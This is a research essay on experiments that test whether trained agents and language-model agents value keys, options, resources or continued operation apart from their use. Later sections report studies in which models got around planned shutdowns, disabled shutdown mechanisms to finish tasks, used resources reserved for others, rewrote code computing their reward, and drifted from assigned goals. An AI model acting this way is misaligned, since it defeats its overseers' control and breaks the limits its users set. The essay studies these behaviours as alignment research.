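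A fee didn't deter people much either. Shin and Ariely charged some players 3 cents for each move, and vanishing doors still made them move more. They describe the fee as doubling the cost of a move. But their table of payments lists an average of 10 cents a click for that version, which would mean the fee raised the cost by only 30%. The result is therefore weaker evidence about expensive options than they suggest.

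The version most useful for testing agents let one group reopen a vanished door at no charge, with a single click that also put the player in the room. Losing a door therefore had no consequences, and the game differed from the one with permanent doors only in that doors shrank and disappeared on the screen. Players still made 10.4 moves, against 6.1 with permanent doors. Shin and Ariely conclude that people dislike losing options more than they enjoy having them. Only 91 people took part across the five groups, so the exact numbers are rough, but the comparison carries over directly to agents. An agent that keeps a door open because it may need the room later has no reason to do so once it can reopen the door for free. If it still spends moves on keeping the door open, it may have learned to avoid anything that looks like a door closing, which is a different problem from wanting what is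 behind the door.

None of these options was unusable, since the other rooms always paid something. Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014), in *Foraging for Alternatives*, doubt that the players were being irrational. They argue that three separate doors suggest the rooms differ, and that the payments are so similar that it is hard to find out they don't. They add that in nature a patch of food runs out as an animal eats from it, so it makes sense to keep other patches within reach.

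Neth and colleagues tested this with 63 students and three imaginary casinos, each with three slot machines. Rumour had it that payments rose slightly the longer a visitor stayed in one casino, fell in another, and stayed the same in the third. In fact the payments followed the same pattern everywhere, so the rumours alone explain the differences in behaviour between casinos. In the casino that supposedly stayed the same, students moved 5.5 times when rooms remained open and 8.9 times when rooms could close, which repeats the original finding. The threat of closure had a much larger effect where students expected payments to fall, and a smaller but still present effect where they expected them to rise. Neth and colleagues also cite *When to Walk Away* (Ejova, Navarro and Perfors, 2009), which used nine options and found that people give up the inferior ones more readily when the differences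 are easier to see.

A small change would turn the door game into a task-removal test. Halfway through, the experimenter tells the players that two of the rooms will pay nothing for the rest of the game, and lets them check this by clicking inside each. The doors to those rooms continue to shrink. Clicking one of these doors then forfeits a payment and only preserves access to an empty room. A comparison group has the same two empty rooms, but their doors never close. If players click the shrinking doors more often than the comparison group clicks its doors, the extra clicks are payments given up to keep an option that can never be usefully exercised.

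The same game could be used to test a trained agent, with its weights frozen and the empty rooms visible to it. But the casino example is a reason to check the agent's training history before interpreting its clicks. If empty rooms sometimes refilled during training, an agent that keeps the door open is waiting for them to refill, and the experimenter has not yet removed the task that made the option valuable.

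## Other explanations for the same behaviour, and the controls for them

An agent that takes a detour for a useless key may value keys regardless of their use, but the detour could have other causes. Schulz and Scheuber borrow a rule for such cases from clinical neuropsychology. A patient with a low score on a memory test may have a poor memory, but may also have concentrated badly that day or failed on purpose. Neuropsychologists check for these possibilities, using signs that don't depend on the score, before they interpret it. An experimenter can likewise use evidence other than the detour to check for other causes before concluding that the agent values the key.

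### Overlooking the missing chest

The agent may take the key because, as far as it can tell, the key still has a use. Sometimes it can't see what has changed. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. In 102 runs it went for the gem 89% of the time, not counting occasions when it had to cross the line to get there. This result couldn't establish that the agent preferred yellow things to lines, because the agent received a much coarser picture than a person would see. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found that lines vanished from that picture about half of the time and gems only about 20% of the time, so in some runs the agent may have had no line to choose. When they redrew both objects so that they stayed visible, the first agent they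 trained still preferred the gem.

In other cases the agent can see that the chest is missing, but its training never gave it a reason to connect the chest with a key's value. Schulz and Scheuber's design for a devaluation experiment on machines includes a separate test of what the agent knows about outcomes. In a maze, the experimenter could place an agent holding a key at a fork, with a chest on the left in half the runs and on the right in the other half. If the agent nearly always turns towards the chest, it can see chests and has learned to use them. It may still ignore them when it decides whether to fetch a key, because a network can use a fact in one decision and not in another.

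### Keeping the key as insurance

In the corridor with a detour, suppose the agent can't rule out a chest just before the exit and puts the chance of meeting one at *p*. The direct route is still worth 0.590 to it, and the 7-step route past the key is worth 0.478 + 0.531*p*. The detour is better when

*p* > 0.112 / 0.531 = 0.211

An agent that cares only about points should take the detour if it thinks it has more than a 21% chance of coming across the chest.

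The chance of a chest needed to justify the detour rises with its length, from 47% for 4 extra steps to 79% for 6. For 8 extra steps, even a certain chest wouldn't justify the detour, so insurance can't explain why an agent takes one that long. But a liking for keys must be worth at least 0.461 of an exit to cause a detour that long. Expectations and likings also add up, so an agent with a liking of 0.1 that sees a 10% chance of a chest takes the 2-step detour, although neither reason would be enough alone.

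The experimenter therefore has to find out what the agent expects. The training record is one source. If chests turned up late or out of sight in a third of the training corridors that looked empty at first, the agent is right to fetch the key. The experimenter can also measure the expectation by giving the agent a key at the start and moving the chest's usual spot to a 7-step side route with no key on it. The calculation is the same as before, so an agent that cares only about points takes the side route if it thinks the chance of a chest is above 21%. A liking for picking up keys gives it no reason to go there.

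A third check compares the longest detour the agent will accept when a chest is in view and when none is. The limits below follow from the same calculations.

| Agent | Most extra steps, chest in view | Most extra steps, no chest |
|---|---|---|
| Cares only about points, expects no chest | 7 | 0 |
| Cares only about points, expects a chest in every corridor | 7 | 7 |
| Cares only about points, sees even odds of a chest in an empty corridor | 7 | 4 |
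| Likes keys at 0.3, expects no chest | 11 | 4 |
| Likes keys at 0.3, expects a chest in every corridor | 11 | 11 |

The agent that takes keys as insurance and the agent that likes keys both accept 4 extra steps in the empty corridor. When the chest is in view, the agent that likes keys should accept a longer detour than the other, because its liking adds to the value of a useful key. This check works best if training contained no detours of 8 to 11 steps, since an agent that went that far for keys would have lost reward and learned not to. Leaving those lengths out makes them unfamiliar, so the experimenter should also check that the agent handles long corridors well.

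Seeing the key fail once or twice may not be enough to convince an agent that it no longer works. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026), small language models play text puzzles in which a key opens a chest 80% of the time, but never opens it if the lock has changed. One kind of lock has a 5% chance of having changed, so an ideal player starts out 95% sure that it hasn't. The player is 79% sure after one failure, 43% after two and 13% after three. If our agent had these beliefs and got one try at the chest on each run, its chance of opening it would be 35% after two failures and 11% after three. It should still pay for the key after the second failure and stop only after the third.

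An experimenter also can't infer an agent's expectation from how often it makes a choice. Before reinforcement learning, the models in this study switched to another tool, such as a hammer, 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. These rates were about equal to the probability an ideal player would assign to the lock having changed. Reinforcement learning moved them to 10% and 77%, because it rewards choosing the better bet, not matching choices to beliefs. An experimenter learns more by varying the price or the odds and finding the point where the agent switches.

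### Reaching for the key out of habit

An agent with one of the value-free habits that Miller and colleagues modelled takes the key because it has often done so before. The length of the detour shouldn't matter much to it, since the sight of the key triggers the action. An agent that values a key at 0.3, by contrast, stops fetching it when the detour adds 5 steps.

A habit also depends on how often the agent has taken an action, whereas a stored value or a want should depend on what the action was worth. To tell these apart, the experimenter can use red keys in nine out of ten training runs and blue keys in the tenth, with each red key opening a chest worth 0.5 and each blue key a chest worth 1. If the agent then collects red keys more readily than blue ones in rooms without chests, habit is the better explanation. The experimenter should also train other agents with the colours swapped,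 in case the network detects red more easily.

### The pull of a colour

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a 5-by-5 maze. They changed only the *random seed*, the number that sets a network's starting weights and, in this case, the training mazes. They tested every agent on the same 1,000 new mazes. Most agents preferred a yellow gem to a red line, though several had no preference. When the line was green, many preferred the line.

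The reason seems to be how computers store colour. Yellow is a high red value and a high green value, which the network receives separately, so it can learn to find a yellow line from either. An agent that uses only the red values can barely detect a green line and goes for the gem, while one that uses only the green values can detect both objects. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek offered agents a red line and a green line on a black background, the agents split roughly evenly. An agent's choice in this test accounted for about 56% of the variation in how strongly agents preferred the gem to the red line. That was less than the researchers expected, so colour doesn't fully explain the preference.

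An agent that fetches a gold key in a room without a chest might go for anything whose colour has a high red value. To test this, the experimenter needs an object of the same colour that never had a use, such as a gold vase, and a key with a new look that the agent has learned opens chests.

An agent that chases a gold vase might still want keys and recognize them by colour. But a want that depends on colour wouldn't carry over to a password, which does the same job as a key but looks nothing like one. People worry about agents that want access or resources of any kind, so whether the agent responds to an object's appearance or its use matters more than whether we call the behaviour a want.

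### Chance and exploration

Agents often pick up objects by accident. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured how often this happens by making one of the two objects invisible. Agents heading for the yellow line stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time, so the researchers counted reaching an object first in 80% of runs as a full preference for it.

Two teams used an invisible coin as a control in the CoinRun video game, because they could not otherwise have told a weak interest in coins from luck. Langosco and colleagues found that agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level missed a randomly placed coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would, so they still paid it some attention. Shah and colleagues trained agents with a different method and found that they earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible.

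Some agents also explore because developers often reward them for visiting new places or varying their choices. Such an agent will go for an unfamiliar object as readily as a useless key. Making the agent always take its likeliest action during the test removes most of the randomness, but not a learned liking for new things. Running the test both with and without this restriction is better, since a weak liking for the key may show only in the agent's less likely choices. In the earlier example, where a liking of 0.1 raised the detour rate from 10% to 31%, about 57 runs with the key and 57 with an empty detour would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

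### Breaking down, or not knowing a better way

An agent in an unfamiliar room may stop behaving sensibly and bump into a key by accident. Shah and colleagues show both this kind of failure and a more competent kind in a single agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck in one place. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it skilfully followed the partner past obstacles and kept losing points. Abdel Sadek and colleagues report that Paul Christiano calls the first kind of failure benign and the second malign. Only the second kind could be evidence that the agent wants something.

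The time an agent takes to reach an object helps to distinguish a preference from a failure to navigate. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze, a trained agent took about 4 steps and a random agent about 96. When the line was blue, some agents became much slower, so their choices are weak evidence of preferences. The average can mislead, though, because an agent that gets stuck in some mazes and does well in most could average 200 steps and still have a median of 4.

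A trained agent can still fail when a room is made simpler. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports that trained agents did poorly on Atari games that had been made easier, or changed only in ways that shouldn't matter, such as colours. Removing a chest also simplifies the room, so the experimenter should check that the agent can still find the exit and fetch a usable key in a room that is otherwise just as unfamiliar.

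Langosco and colleagues propose a more formal check. They compare the probability of the agent's path if the agent were pursuing some reward with its probability if the agent were a *device*, a fixed rule that pursues nothing. If the first probability is higher on average, they count the agent as goal-directed. They did this calculation in a small grid, but it quickly becomes impractical because it has to cover every reward and every device under consideration. The check also doesn't identify the goal. In CoinRun, an agent heading for the right-hand end might have learned to move right or to move towards a wall, and they needed further experiments before they could favour the first.

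An agent may also navigate well but not have learned to skip the key. In the corridor, every good training run went past the key, so the agent has never practised the direct route. If it takes the detour even when the experimenter removes the key, it is repeating a learned route rather than going for the key. Training should include runs in which the direct route was best, for example because the detour had no key.

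Shah and colleagues suggest a way to find out whether an agent has a skill that it doesn't use. They call a model capable of a task if it can learn to do the task well with little further training compared with learning it from scratch. The experimenter could train a copy of the agent on the direct route for a few runs and see whether it learns much faster than a new network. It has to be a copy, because the extra runs would also discourage the original from taking keys.

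Another useful check comes from neuropsychology. On a recognition test with two possible answers, someone who remembers nothing gets about half right, so a person who gets far fewer right must know the answers and be avoiding them. Similarly, an agent that can't tell the door to a chest from the door to a useless key should choose each about half the time. If it chooses the door to the useless key in 95 runs out of 100, it can tell the doors apart, but it could still be wrong about what each one is worth.

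### Crossing use, look and action

These explanations predict different results when the experimenter varies three features at once. The key is either useful or useless. It either looks as it did in training or looks different, for example like a silver rod that the agent learned to use on chests in a short extra round of training. The agent gets it either by walking onto it, as before, or by pulling a lever that it has used only to release other things.

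This gives eight combinations. In the four with a chest, the agent should fetch the key every time. If it doesn't, it lacks the skill or doesn't recognize the key, and the result for the matching combination without a chest can't be interpreted. The table gives the predictions for the four combinations without a chest and for the side route past the chest's usual spot. "Yes" means the agent takes the detour clearly more often than an identical empty detour.

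| Explanation | Old look, old action | Old look, new action | New look, old action | New look, new action | Key in hand, side route past the chest's spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants keys regardless of use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Value-free habit | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Attraction to the look | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Overlooks the missing chest, or insures against one | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
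| Acts at random | No | No | No | No | No |

The last column is included because the other four can't distinguish a want from a mistaken or cautious expectation. The design also doesn't rule out an outdated stored value for the key, since the extra round gives the silver rod a stored value too. To test for that, the experimenter has to let learning resume and see whether the agent stops.

Real agents may fit several rows at once, and crossing the features lets the experimenter estimate how much each contributes. Suppose an agent takes an empty detour in 10% of runs. It takes the useless key in 72% of runs with the old look and old action, 60% with the old look and new action, 30% with the new look and old action, and 20% with the new look and new action. Averaged over the two actions, the old look raises the rate from 25% to 66%. Averaged over the two looks, the old action raises it from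 40% to 51%. So most of the pull comes from the look and a little from habit. The remaining 10 points between the new look with the new action and the empty detour might come from wanting the key.

None of this shows where the preference came from. Schulz and Scheuber point out that comparing an agent with an untrained copy shows only that training changed the agent, not which part of training did it. They recommend using a copy that goes through the same history with one feature removed. In their earlier experiment, pairs of identical copies of a small language model took the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on what it did. That copy later learned a new task faster in all 16 pairs. In a test with keys, the second copy would pick up as many keys and earn as many points, but the chest would open with or without a key. If both copies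 later give something up to get useless keys, the keys' usefulness in training wasn't what made them attractive.

### Wants that the test misses

A test can also miss a real liking for the key, most simply because the detour to reach it was too long, as 8 steps would be for an agent with a weak liking. The experimenter should start with two routes of equal length, where even a tiny liking decides the choice, and gradually lengthen the one with the key. Because an agent may also prefer left to right, the key should be on each side in half of the runs.

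The agent's want may also depend on how closely a room resembles those in training. An agent could ignore keys in a bare room but still collect surplus ones in the mazes where it normally works. Strictly, that want isn't context-free, but a developer who will use the agent in such mazes should still worry about it. The experimenter can test the agent in a series of rooms, starting with a training room whose chest is walled off and ending with a bare room, and note where the behaviour stops. If the agent starts struggling to find the exit at the same point, it has probably lost the skill to navigate rather than its interest in keys. One of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents did worse than random whenever both lines were pure red, green or blue, yet it strongly preferred purple ones. A test with only pure colours would have missed that preference.

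Training can also teach an agent to pass one particular test. If the developers included rooms without chests in training, or trained several agents and kept one that ignored the key, they can learn little about other rooms from a good result in such a room. Schulz and Scheuber list a similar problem, a trained change that appears only with the format or wording of the training data. The experimenter can control for this by holding some tests back, for example by training on rooms without chests and then testing with sealed chests, surplus keys and runs that end too soon. An agent built on a language model may also have read about such tests or recognize that it is in one, which isn't a concern with small maze agents.

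A model that learns to stop in one situation sometimes stops in others too. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could teach a model to switch tools after the usual one failed. They tested this on nine pairs of obstacles and tools, and when a model learned to switch, it almost always did so for all nine. In one run, the model never tried the other tool for one of the obstacles during reinforcement learning, yet its chance of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. But all nine puzzles had the same simple text format, so we can't tell from them how far a lesson about empty rooms would generalize.

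### How many agents to train

Running more tests on one agent measures that agent's behaviour more precisely, but it doesn't show how the result of the same training would vary with different starting weights. A claim about a training method needs several agents trained separately from different random seeds, and copies of one agent's weights don't count as separate agents.

Seeds matter more when agents differ more from one another. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues carried out 210 training runs, varying how rare the right moment to switch was. The model learned to switch for none of the nine obstacles in 138 runs, for all nine in 53, and for only some of them in 19. The average, between two and three obstacles, describes almost none of these models. Whether a run succeeded depended largely on the expected number of groups of attempts containing a successful switch, with even odds at about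 35. Even with the same settings, one run could succeed and another fail.

Detecting rare outcomes requires training many more agents. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, changing only the seed. Just one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. If one agent in 500 values keys, a researcher who trains ten has about a 2% chance of seeing one that does, and would need to train about 1,500 for a 95% chance.

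The next table shows what a researcher can conclude if no tested agent shows the behaviour. The right-hand column gives the largest share of agents that could have the behaviour while still leaving a one-in-twenty chance that no tested agent shows it.

| Agents trained, none with the behaviour | Share that could still have it |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |

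The number of agents needed therefore depends on the claim. One agent that passes every control is enough to show that a method can produce a context-free want. If all ten agents tested have one, the method probably produces it at least 74% of the time, which supports the claim that it usually does. To claim that fewer than a tenth of agents have the want, a researcher needs at least 30 agents with no cases among them. Comparing two methods takes even more agents. If one method produces the want in 30% of agents and the other in 50%, a researcher needs about 93 agents from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

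Many studies use far fewer seeds. The tests on Atari games used three for each setting. Shah and colleagues left out the best and worst agents in their grid with monsters, which makes an average steadier but may discard exactly the agents with an unusual want. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a finding by Henderson and colleagues that small numbers of seeds can change a study's conclusions, and mentions two alternatives to single averages. The interquartile mean, which is commonly recommended, has the same problem as leaving out the best and worst agents, because it averages only the middle half of the results and ignores anything that happens in only a few agents at either end. A performance profile shows what share of runs exceeds each score, which suits rare wants much better.

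Small environments make it practical to train this many agents. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simplified maze cut a training run from about 40 hours of processor time to 40 minutes, so training 100 agents takes about 67 hours instead of 4,000. They consider such experiments infeasible for the largest models. Testers of those models usually have a single trained version, and their findings may not hold if the developer retrains the model with a different seed.

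## Testing agents built on language models

Developers train a *language model* to predict the next word in a very large amount of human writing, and then usually train it further, often with rewards. They make it an agent by having it read a description of its situation, choose an action in words, read what happened and choose again. Unlike the maze agents, which learned about keys only by walking into them, a language model has read about keys, money, passwords and computing power before it receives its first reward.

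Language models are trained on large amounts of text, which makes it harder to say where a preference came from. Suppose a language model gives something up for a key it can't use. Rewards may have made it value keys, as Turner's argument would suggest. But people who find a key in a story or a game usually pick it up and need it later, so the model may just be following a pattern in its training text. An experimenter can check the reward function of a small maze, but can't check all the text a language model was trained on.

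Some parts of the test become easier, because the experimenter can tell the agent in one sentence, without lamps, that a storeroom has closed for good. But the agent may not believe it. In the corridor with a detour, an agent that cared only about points was right to fetch the key if it put the chance of a chest above 21%. A model trained on many stories in which a seemingly useless object turns out to matter could easily be that unsure.

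As with a maze agent with a memory, freezing the weights doesn't stop the agent from adjusting its behavior, because it can read the record of its earlier choices in its *context*, the text it can currently read. Schulz and Scheuber distinguish changes that vanish when a new conversation starts from changes that survive because they are in the weights. To find out what training did, an experimenter has to start every run in a new conversation and delete any notes the agent has written for itself.

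### A key and no door

The grid study mentioned earlier, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested a language model with a key that had no possible use. The agent, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, saw the whole grid as rows of symbols and was instructed to reach a goal in as few steps as possible. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run.

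When the researchers removed the door, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of the moves that strayed from a shortest route took it towards the key. In another grid without a door, two routes to the goal were equally short and a key lay on one of them. The agent picked up that key in 67.3% of runs.

The key was useless in both of these grids, and the agent could see that there was no door. But its instructions explained that keys unlock doors, stressed that it must pick up the key before opening a door, and included an example with a key and a door. An agent that followed these instructions without checking for a door would also fetch the key. Schulz and Scheuber describe a similar problem in a study of chatbots gambling on a slot machine. Half of the prompts suggested that the machine might have hidden patterns, and the reasoning the researchers scored as an illusion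 of control was most prominent with those prompts.

Asking the model whether the grid has a door wouldn't settle this. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* that most models estimate a block's height reasonably well when that is the whole task, but much worse when it is one step in a larger task. GPT-OSS-20B might likewise correctly say whether there is a door when asked, but not check for one on its way to the goal.

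The percentages are also hard to interpret without a baseline. On an open grid, a move in a random direction brings the agent closer to any given square about half the time, so 75% is a weaker pull than it sounds. The 75% also covers few moves, since 97.2% of the agent's moves were on a shortest route. With two equal routes, an agent that ignored the key might pick it up in half of the runs, but it might also favour that route for some other reason. The researchers ran the same grid without the key but didn't report how often the agent took that route. They also didn't include an object that never had a use, such as the vase in the earlier design.

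The researchers conjecture that the agent associates keys with progress in games and that its instructions don't always override this association. If so, the agent learned its attraction to keys from text. The experiment can't show whether rewards played any part, because the researchers tested an existing model without training it on keys.

### Told copies and forecasts

Schulz and Scheuber call this rival explanation *extrapolation*, meaning that the model gives the response one would predict from its training text. Their main example is a study in which GPT-4 filled in an anxiety questionnaire. Its score was low without any other text first, high after it read a story about a traumatic event, and in between if it then read a relaxation text. GPT-4 may have been in something like an anxious state that the relaxation text relieved, or it may have given the answers that anyone familiar with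 writing about trauma would expect.

To check whether a result is predictable in this way, they propose asking models that took no part in the experiment to *forecast* it. The forecast uses at least two models from other developers, including, if possible, one that finished training before the study appeared. Each model reads what the subject read and predicts the result, once for a person and once for a model, under several wordings. If the forecasts match the result, the experiment can't distinguish a real state from extrapolation. When Schulz and Scheuber tried this on the anxiety study, all three models from other developers predicted the direction and size of both changes. A forecast can also be wrong for unrelated reasons, such as the forecasting model's sensitivity to wording, so a wrong forecast only marks the result as worth investigating.

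The same check would work for the key. An experimenter would give the forecasting models the instructions and the grid without a door, and have them predict how often a person or a model would fetch the key. If the predicted rate were about one run in six, the 17% could be explained without assuming that the agent wants the key.

A forecaster needs a text to read, and there is none for a preference that thousands of rewards have built into a model's weights. Schulz and Scheuber instead propose a *told copy*, which is the model as it was before the training, with a text description of the training history in its context. Suppose a model trained with rewards on office jobs pays to keep a useless password in 40% of runs, up from 5% before the training. If the told copy pays in 35% of runs, the description alone produces nearly the whole effect, and the experimenter can't credit the effect to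 the rewards. If the told copy stays at 5%, the training did something that the description didn't. This last conclusion holds only if the copy can make use of such a description, which the experimenter has to check on a separate task.

Reading about an experience can also produce responses that only look like those produced by having it. Schulz and Scheuber cite an experiment by Olsson and Phelps in which people came to fear a face. Some received a shock after seeing it, some watched another person receive one, and some were only told that a shock would follow. All three groups responded to the face when they could see it clearly. When it appeared too briefly for them to notice, the group that had only been told no longer responded. One test is therefore not enough, because a told copy might match a trained model in that test and differ from it in another.

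Rewards may also strengthen a *persona*, a character the model learned from text. A model might grab passwords because training has pushed it towards the power-hungry computers of fiction, rather than because passwords were useful in its own jobs. A told copy doesn't rule this out. Schulz and Scheuber's test is to instruct another copy, with none of the training history, to play the character and see whether it behaves the same way.

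### A devaluation experiment still to be run

Schulz and Scheuber also propose adapting the devaluation experiment from rats to a language model, but they have not run it. The agent earns rewards for responding to cues. One copy trains briefly and an identical copy trains at length. The experimenter then makes the outcome worthless, and the agent either hears about the change or discovers it during an extra phase in which the outcome earns nothing. The experimenter then tests both copies without feedback. A "told" copy reads the training history instead of going through it.

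They designed the experiment to compare the two explanations raised earlier for why people with obsessive-compulsive disorder keep responding when it no longer serves a purpose, weak goal-directed control and unusually strong habits. For an agent that keeps responding, the two accounts make these predictions:

| Account | Brief or long training | Knowledge of which response earns which outcome | Effect of silencing the habit pathway |
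|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | Keeps responding after either | Poor | Still keeps responding |
| Excessive habit | Keeps responding only after long training | Good | Stops |

Silencing means switching off the part of the network that links the cue directly to the response. The text that the model reads stays the same, so extrapolation from that text does not predict a change in its behaviour. The other two predictions are less informative, because a model that has read about habits could produce the pattern in the second row without having a habit. Long training may not produce a habit at all, as de Wit and colleagues found with people. The larger obstacle is that silencing requires a habit pathway that can be told apart from the rest of the network, which Schulz and Scheuber say is rarely possible in current networks.

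An agent that wanted the outcome for its own sake would fit neither row, because it would know which response earned the outcome and would keep responding even with the habit pathway silenced. An agent that didn't believe the announcement would show the same pattern, so the experiment would also need the checks on what the agent expects.

Schulz and Scheuber then audited 43 published studies, most of which describe a machine in psychiatric terms such as anxious or addicted. No study of a machine trained on text, including their own experiment with sixteen pairs of copies, had tested and excluded extrapolation, since none had measured a forecast or run a told copy. One AI safety study in the audit comes close to Turner's concern. Its researchers trained models on a series of tasks in which the models could get the reward without doing the task. The models later rewrote a mock-up of the code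 that computed their reward, rarely but measurably. The study had no told copy, so we don't know whether a description of those tasks would have had the same effect. Two language models classified the studies for the audit and agreed on 41 of the 43, but no person has checked their classifications.

### Shortcuts with and without a use

One large experiment, *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), varies whether something is useful to a language model. It gave ten models seven tasks in simulated computer systems. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as using resources set aside for someone else or getting around a planned shutdown. Each model attempted each task three times under each of eight conditions, for 1,680 runs. A program then inspected the system to see whether the model had taken the shortcut, so the result didn't depend on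 the model's own account.

The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%, including two cases the researchers added by hand. The rate varied widely between conditions. The table's counts for the vague rules and for the two conditions that allowed the shortcut follow from the percentage differences that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report.

| Rules on the shortcut | Official procedure | Is the shortcut useful? | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
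|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Works | Yes | 4 |
| Vague | Works | Yes | 14 |
| Forbidden | Blocked | Yes | 37 |
| Allowed | Works | Yes | 17 |
| Allowed | Works | No | 1 |

The last two rows differ only in whether the shortcut is useful, and the behaviour almost disappears when it is not. This is the best available evidence that language models mostly pursue resources and continued operation for the sake of a task. A model that wanted extra resources regardless of their use could have taken them, since it had permission and little to lose. A review of the run records by other language models also supports this. It found that 83 of the 86 cases were shortcuts directed at the task, and that in 74 of them the model had tried the official procedure first.

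The condition in the last row still isn't a full unusable-resource test, because the shortcut was useless for the task but the extra resources might have served a later job. This doesn't weaken the low count, since a remaining use would only have made the shortcut more tempting. The count does call for caution because each model had just 21 runs in this condition. A model that took useless shortcuts 13% of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of taking none. The models also differed widely. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none in any condition.

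The experiment also wasn't a task-removal test, because each run started fresh and no model had spent weeks relying on a shortcut before the shortcut lost its purpose.

### When a temporary goal has served its purpose

An experiment with a simulated investment fund partly follows that sequence. In *Technical Report*, a study of *goal drift*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put language models in charge of the fund with the main goal of minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. They told the models to maximize profits first, until the fund reached a certain size, and then return to the main goal. They were looking for early signs of *intrinsification*, in which an AI system adopts an instrumental goal, such as making money, as a permanent one.

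They compared each agent with one that had pursued low emissions from the start, and measured drift in two ways. The first is how much less of its budget the agent put into low-emission companies after the switch than the comparison agent did. If the comparison agent invested 80% of its budget in them and the tested agent 60%, the drift is 0.2. The second is how much more of the fund's value remained in high-emission companies at the end, which shows whether the agent failed to sell what it had bought for profit.

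Agents drifted more after pursuing profit for longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 trading quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never underinvested in low-emission companies in 240 runs, and even after 64 quarters it kept only slightly too many old shares in the most difficult conditions. The agents were generally worse at selling old shares than at choosing new ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, bought almost entirely the right shares but kept more of the old ones the longer it had pursued profit.

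The agents had a task that made profit worth pursuing, and after it ended, some of them kept the profitable shares at the expense of their main goal. But money remained useful in every condition, because the fund went on investing and its profits could still pay for low-emission shares. An agent that kept profitable shares despite instructions to sell them might also have been weighing a larger budget later against emissions now.

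Copying probably explains the drift better than wanting does. When Arike and colleagues replaced the agent's earlier replies with nonsense sentences, agents drifted more as the number of nonsense replies grew. Filling the same space with one repeated word fragment had much less effect. So agents seem to continue whatever pattern of replies they find in their context, much as Gopher copied its needless questions. Arike and colleagues call this result only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant. Continuing a pattern is closer to a value-free habit than to a want. Everitt and colleagues had the same problem when they counted how many times a model measured a block before giving its estimate. Language models can get stuck repeating an output, so a high count may mean either that the model was determined or that it was stuck in a loop.

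The drift also came entirely from the agents' context, so a new conversation would presumably have removed it. Arike and colleagues studied only goals given in the agents' instructions and didn't change the models' weights, whereas Turner's argument is about what rewards do to those weights. They tested models from 2024 and advise against using the test to compare later ones.

### Staying switched on to finish the job

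Nearly every agent has the option to keep running. Palisade Research built a setting in which models sometimes resisted shutdown, which many people took as a sign of self-preservation. In 2025 Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda investigated the setting in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. They read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote while it worked and concluded that the model was trying, misguidedly, to complete what it took to be its main goal. When they stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance stopped.

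*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, a later and much larger study, doesn't contradict them about the motive. It covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several of the models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to complete a simple task. How often they did so depended on how strong and clear the instruction to allow the shutdown was, and on where it appeared. Models were less likely to obey it in the system prompt, which holds an agent's standing instructions, than in the user's message.

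Clearer instructions had a similar effect in *Instrumental Choices*. When the researchers repeated the blocked-procedure condition with the two Gemini models on three of the tasks, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A reminder to report obstacles instead of breaking rules reduced this to 4 of 18.

Staying on was useful to Gemini 2.5 Pro because a shutdown would have interrupted its work. The clarified prompt told the model which of two instructions took priority, but the model would still have needed to stay on to finish. The result shows that whatever drew the model towards staying on was weaker than a clear instruction, but a desire to stay on regardless of context could be that weak too.

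To separate the two, an experimenter could let the agent finish its task, confirm that nothing remains to be done, and only then announce the shutdown, so that resisting would no longer help with any task. The agent should also have to give something up to keep running, such as part of its score. The instructions should leave it free to do so, because otherwise the test would measure obedience.

### Preferences between described situations

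Another approach is to ask a model what it prefers and check whether its preferences have the structure of instrumental value. Mazeika and colleagues did this in *Utility Engineering* (2025), using 20 scenarios. Each scenario has two starting situations and two endings, with stated chances of each start leading to each ending. They estimated how much a model values each start and ending.

Suppose one starting situation leads to a good ending 70% of the time and another does so 20% of the time. A model that values the good ending at 1 and the bad one at 0, and cares about the starting situations only for what they lead to, should value them at 0.7 and 0.2. Mazeika and colleagues looked for the ending values that best fit all of a model's preferences in a scenario and called the remaining mismatch the *instrumentality loss*. The fit improved as models became more capable, which suggests that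 they value some situations for what they lead to.

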